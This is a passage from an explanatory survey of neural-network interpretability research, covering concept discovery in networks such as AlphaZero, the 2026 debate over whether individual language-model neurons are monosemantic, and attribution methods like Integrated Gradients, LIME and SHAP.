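Because Sakata and colleagues fitted their maps to human taxonomies, they could find only those taxonomies. Two other methods need less guidance. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers whether one concept falls under another from how strongly each projects onto attributes such as "can fly" or "has fur", so it still requires a list of attributes. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs no such list and uses only the model's parameters. On four sets of concepts covering animals, plants, events and cognition, its accuracy was 59–88% for the model Phi-2 and 45–92% for Pythia-70M. These wide ranges suggest that some taxonomies are much easier to recover than others. Pythia-70M has only 70 million parameters, so its 92% on one set also fits Nava and Wyart's view that much of the structure comes from simple word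 statistics.

### Useful patterns that people did not expect

A network can give the right label for an unexpected reason. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the figure was about 22%. It rose to 81% when the same architecture was trained on images with randomised textures. The architecture could therefore learn shapes, but ordinary training led it to rely on texture, an easier cue. A neuron labelled "cat" because it responds to photographs of cats might actually detect cat fur.

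Networks can also learn useful patterns that, unlike texture, are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They changed each training picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person but made a trained network assign it to a randomly chosen class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then relabelled the picture with that class and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the new training pictures looked wrongly labelled, yet the new network classified about 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly on a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10%. It could have learned this only from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that predict the class.

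Even a task with a familiar solution can yield an unfamiliar one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. People might add first and then subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead represented each number as an angle around a circle, by means of sines and cosines at a few frequencies (its Fourier components). With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, it combined the two numbers a and b through the identity

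cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency gives near misses almost the same score, but summing over several frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher score. Sines and cosines are human concepts, so people could understand the solution once they had found it, though a search for sums and carried digits would have missed it.

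### Concepts that are missing from the input

Methods that look for whatever activates a neuron also overlook concepts that inhibit it. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and some other source of positive input. Network A's output in the XOR example works this way, since the neuron for "both on" has a weight of −2. Searching for the input that maximises activation removes the inhibiting concept, so Hesse and colleagues also search for the input that minimises activation.

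They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and inserted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 when the patch showed what most inhibited the neuron, but only to 2.68 when the patch was random. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for random patches. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where activation fell from −0.14 to −0.24, compared with −0.18 for random patches. Many of the inhibiting patches showed classes similar to those the neuron helped recognise. For example, a neuron important for recognising border collies responded less when the patch showed parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog.

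This matters when people try to correct a network. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a colourful patch. They penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, and accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%. When they moved the patches to the malignant lesions, accuracy was 41%, because the network still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised accuracy to 59% on these images and to 81% on images without patches, the same as a network trained without the misleading patches.

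### Teaching people what AlphaZero learned

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a concept that a network has and they do not. DeepMind's program AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. It reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

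They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences from its search. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that it was a direction v in the network's activations. To find it, they solved

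minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and worse sequences. Minimising the objective favours vectors with few non-zero entries, and the constraint requires the concept to be at least as present along the preferred sequence as along the worse one. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

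This produced many candidates, some familiar and some tied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them for teachability. For each candidate, they found more positions that fitted it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For useful concepts, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

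A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from the activations on AlphaZero's games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, which supports the idea that there was something new to find. This evidence is indirect because a dimension need not correspond to a concept.

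Four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without labels or descriptions of the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

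| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was small and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers doubt that this had much effect on such experienced players, but the experiment cannot rule it out. They compared the student network's progress with training on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

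One grandmaster's score rose from none of four puzzles to two of four on a concept that involves small manoeuvres to prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a lasting advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

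Schut and colleagues describe this concept loosely, as exploiting weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, and concede that it may not be clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. They chose to teach through examples partly because an adequate description might require new words. The grandmaster's improvement suggests that a person can start to use a learned concept before anyone has defined it.

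## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's chess concepts in directions that combine many activations. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could instead find out what activates each neuron and name it. By the early 2020s, most interpretability researchers had concluded that individual neurons mix too many concepts for this to work. In 2026, several groups published evidence that neurons in modern language models are far easier to interpret than researchers had believed, though others disputed how much that evidence shows.

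### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, in which one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. Such a neuron's activation doesn't reveal which of these things is present. A person who saw only the cats would also give the neuron a label that doesn't cover the cars.

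Early attempts to count the interpretable neurons in language models found very few. Cammarata recalls two attempts from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started generated explanations of neurons automatically and, by its most generous measure, counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

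### Three concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation for these results was the superposition hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

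d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present. To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of this vector with the concept's direction and applies ReLU:

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
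|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept occurs alone, the overlap causes no error, because it only produces negative numbers, which ReLU turns into zero. When two occur together, each cancels half of the other. When all three occur, they cancel completely, so the next layer cannot tell this case from one where none of them occurs.

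Whether overlapping directions reduce error depends on how often concepts occur together. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error of the three readings is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two concepts a neuron each and always guessing the average for the third has an expected error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the overlapping arrangement has about 1/65 of the error of the alternative. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.5 the overlapping arrangement has more than twice the error. Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off in small networks trained to represent a list of features in fewer dimensions. The networks stored extra features in overlapping directions when features were rare, but kept the most important ones and dropped the rest when features were common.

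Neither neuron in the example stands for one concept. The first has an activation of 1 for concept 1 and −0.5 for either of the others, so superposition makes neurons polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as requiring more linearly represented features than the activations have dimensions. Two concepts stored in two neurons along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't meet that definition and don't interfere with each other, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

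If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover the underlying directions and label those instead of individual neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata helped produce the original evidence for polysemantic neurons while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The essay argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread that evidence. MIT Technology Review covered the argument on 19 October 2026. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share.

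The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller versions used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should instead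 start to combine unrelated concepts.

For language models, the essay's main figure concerns the "poles" of a neuron. Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate that lets u through or blocks it. Since u can be negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction to w. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts the two separately.

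In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining appearance of polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job to neighbouring cases as training proceeds. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

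Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% too literally. The share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what the person counting regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also reported "unrelated jobs" for that neuron, but most were places where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. Correcting such errors is reasonable, but an auditor who keeps looking for a connection will often find one, so the estimate needs a test that doesn't rely on the auditor's judgement.

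### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Causal experiments provide part of such a test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether neurons can replace autoencoder features in a circuit. A circuit is a small set of connected internal parts said to carry out a particular behaviour, in this case subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder examples put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

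The researchers used 300 such pairs to give each neuron an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the preference for the right verb, and put the highest-scoring neurons in the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and checked that the preference remained. They then fixed only the circuit's neurons and checked that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, passed both tests almost perfectly, although the count treats a neuron at two token positions as two neurons. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

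Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the output of an MLP layer instead of its neurons' activations. The output is a vector that already adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. Their explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training. There is no similar pressure for concepts to line up with the axes of the output vector. A more accurate attribution method removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoders.

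The experiment shows that a few neurons are enough for one narrow behaviour, but not that each neuron stands for one concept, since it could also take part in unrelated circuits. A second task gave more evidence about what neurons represent. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

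People chose both of those tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same prompts, and tested the resulting groups on another ten million. After "an", one group of six neurons makes the model favour words that start with a vowel. Removing the group changed the predictions greatly, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99 from the original. The researchers also tried keeping only those six and four general-purpose neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing the other neurons in the same layers, about 86,000 of them, produced a divergence of only 0.053.

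Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, for tasks like closing brackets, copying a filename and multiplying. But a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. The computations behind the other prompts may be spread over too many neurons, or the search may have missed the groups. The neurons in the "an" group can also compensate for one another, so removing any one of them does almost nothing, and the natural unit for that behaviour seems to be the group.

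In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested all kinds of text at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model replaces each large MLP layer with many small ones ("experts"), and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

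This result comes from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest has about 36 times as many neurons, however, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models (those without experts), though to very different degrees:

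| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also corrects the original figure, because Tigges and colleagues had omitted one expert, which processes every token, from the ablation. Including that expert's neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

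Expert neurons may also look selective partly because of the router, since a neuron that receives only similar tokens will look selective whatever it computes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

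These results count against the idea that labelling neurons would make a large model easy to follow, because nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token of output. Despite the study's title, they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a single token even if each had only one job.

### Can a short description predict a neuron?

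Tigges and colleagues also tried asking what a neuron computes instead of how many concepts it represents. For each strong activation of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They conclude, more modestly than the title of Cammarata's essay, that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, which a short description can capture.

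To check such descriptions, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write down what each one does. Another model, the judge, then received only the description and had to use it:

- *Detection.* The judge predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token, for passages in which the neuron is strongly active. Replacing the ablated neuron with these predictions undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable.
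- *Synthesis.* The judge wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of it produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests don't require anyone to decide whether the neuron's triggers belong together. A vague description would fail the second test, since it couldn't be used to predict how active the neuron is at one word compared with the next. The 95% result on the detection test is weaker evidence than it seems, because "text about Colorado" is enough to pick out passages about Colorado from random ones. Telling them apart from passages about Utah would be a stronger test. The synthesis test shows only that a description captures something that activates the neuron, so it would not reveal a second, unrelated trigger.

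The descriptions work best for strong activations, and another group found the same limit. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) scored neurons on whether a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different ones. On their strongest activations, neurons did about as well as the features of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. On activations sampled from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse. They conclude that individual neurons are polysemantic over that wider range. How much this matters depends on how much the weak activations contribute to the output, which the ablation experiments measure.

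Transcoders provide some of the best evidence that individual neurons are meaningful units. Training can point a transcoder's features in any direction, so if neurons were arbitrary mixtures of concepts, there would be no reason for features to line up with them. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose input and output weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. But they were active far more often than other features and accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations in those layers. They were rare in early layers.

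Features that match a neuron were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer from this that the other features mostly reflect the transcoder's own training. That is less clear for very large dictionaries. With a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, and only 10,500 of those matched a neuron.

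Neurons did much worse than transcoder features at detecting particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the best neuron did so in 20.1% of cases. Ordinary models evidently don't have a separate neuron for each common phrase, although they can still make use of the phrase.

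### One output for two reasons

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in the output when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, which concern unrelated topics, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John".

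This reading works because a neuron can only add one vector, or its opposite, to the residual stream. That vector could still mix two concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to another layer, so researchers can compare neurons across layers. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses these outputs to steer models and detect harmful text.

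Facts were the hardest case. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still consist of parts that people can read, though examining only one of those neurons would not reveal it.

### Where compression may remain

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons share 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition therefore exists in the stream but not in the neurons, at least in a well-trained model that is close to its full capacity. The stream needs compression much more, and overlapping directions everywhere would create so much noise that the effort of correcting it would probably outweigh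 the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts and found fewer parts than neurons in the MLP layers.

The first three points are arguments from efficiency, and training may not find the most efficient solution. But the view fits the other evidence well. It would explain why Arora and colleagues found compact circuits in the activations but not in the MLP outputs, which are vectors in the residual stream.

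It also means that readable neurons might not make a network's wiring readable. In the example with three concepts, suppose that one neuron writes concept 2 to the stream and a later neuron reads concept 1. The two concepts' directions have a dot product of −0.5, so the weights show a connection between the neurons that serves no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and warn that they can suggest a functional link between parts that never interact on real text. Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, still described neurons themselves as polysemantic, but their point about the stream would hold even if every neuron had a perfect label.

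The stream's own axes are perhaps slightly less arbitrary than the argument from rotation suggests. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 language models on the same 627 sentences. They matched each axis of one model's hidden representation with the most similar axis of another, then repeated the comparison after rotating the axes at random. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference. It lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but did so in all 12 comparisons. It also reduced matches with recordings of human brain activity by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The best possible rotation did better than the original axes, however, so there is still reason to search for other directions in the stream.

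### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of the dispute can be tested. A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai is meant to test whether people who don't know what answer to expect can reproduce the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. Researchers can also check whether early layers and dense models are as readable as the late layers and the mixture-of-experts model that supplied much of the best evidence.

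It is also unclear which texts the results hold for. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something new. The essay calls for tests on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to break the model's rules. It also proposes that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron whose label fits well on ordinary text could behave quite differently on such inputs.

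Other disagreements are about what counts as one concept. The InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars represents two concepts if a concept is a kind of object, but one, "V shape", if a concept is a visual pattern. "Diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, but "iy" belongs with them only because of how the neuron developed. The "John" neuron has one function or two depending on which end of it a person examines. These choices change the percentage without changing the network. But a good description must also predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, which limits the options. If "V shape" is correct, the neuron should also respond to a V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car.

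According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published experiments since October, which somewhat weakens Potts's objection that the essay is a hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton was estimating how much of a model's computation people can explain, while Cammarata was estimating how many of its neurons they can label. Shilov and colleagues used both neurons and causal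 tests, and still accounted for part of the prediction on only about a tenth of prompts.

Commercial interests are also involved. Cammarata, Tigges and Shilov did this work at Goodfire, and *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (The Information, November 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company. But the case for readable neurons doesn't rest on Goodfire alone. Arora and colleagues worked at Transluce and Stanford, while Shabalin and Piotrowski, and Shone and Dunlap, worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

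Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, people will still need separate techniques to read them, because the weights contain no labels. Tigges and colleagues used attribution, clustering and AI agents to find out what neurons do. They did not need a second network to rewrite the activations first, which removes one source of error. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

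## How well do methods work that show which inputs mattered?

A person whose loan application is rejected will probably want to know which parts of it counted against them. Attribution methods are designed to show this by scoring how much each input, such as an income figure, a word or a pixel, contributed to a particular output. They don't require labels for neurons, and some require only the ability to run the model. The scores depend on the definition of "contributed", which differs among the four best-known methods.

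### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

In a linear model, the score for a class is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so the size of each weight shows how strongly its input affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but for very small changes to a particular image it behaves almost as if it were. Its weights at that image are the gradient:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the class score and xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed these values with a single backward pass, much like the one used in training, but measured sensitivity to the pixels instead of the network's weights. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute value among its colour channels and displayed the results as a saliency map.

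The maps were good enough to help locate objects, but this doesn't prove they are faithful, because a network may also use the background. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where the leaf may be part of the evidence.

They also identify a problem with the gradient itself. It measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be zero even for an input that the output depends on. Their example has one input and one ReLU:

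f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the input:

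IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The inputs' scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough to approximate this total to within 5%.

The baseline affects the scores, though. If it is a black image, every black pixel in the input gets a score of 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. Integrated Gradients would then assign no importance to the black pixels of a black cat, even if the network recognised the cat by its colour.

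### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
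4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few parts and minimising the weighted squared error.

LIME uses the coefficients of a linear model as its explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Measuring accuracy on similar posts could not have exposed this problem, because those posts had the same pattern.

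Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. LIME's linear model may also fit the original model poorly even close to the input, although users can measure how poorly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random makes the result uncertain.

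### SHAP, and what it gives for XOR

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when a given input arrives. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

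φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The missing inputs take baseline values or an average over the data.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores, plus a constant for the case where no input is known, add up to the output. Missing inputs score zero. An input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so in practice their Kernel SHAP method estimates the values from a sample of sets. It works like LIME, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

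These properties don't guarantee that an input that matters gets a nonzero score, as XOR shows. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), switching on x₁ first changes the output from 0 to 1, and then switching on x₂ changes it back to 0, so x₁ gets +1 and x₂ gets −1. In the other order the scores are reversed. Each input's average score is therefore 0, although switching off either one would change the output.

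Defenders of attribution can reply that the baseline was a poor choice. Other baselines do give informative scores for the same input:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all four inputs | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The baseline (0, 1) gives an output of 1. Scores computed against it explain why the output is 0 instead, and they correctly point to the first input. The reply works if the user knows which comparison they want.

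Shapley values calculated with any baseline from the table cannot distinguish the two XOR networks from earlier, one of which counts its inputs while the other detects each input on its own. These values depend only on the outputs, which are the same for both networks. Gradients can distinguish the networks because they behave differently between the four training inputs. At (0.75, 0.5), for instance, the gradient is (−1, −1) for the first network and (1, −1) for the second. But if two networks give the same output for every possible input, gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give them identical scores, whatever concepts the networks use internally.

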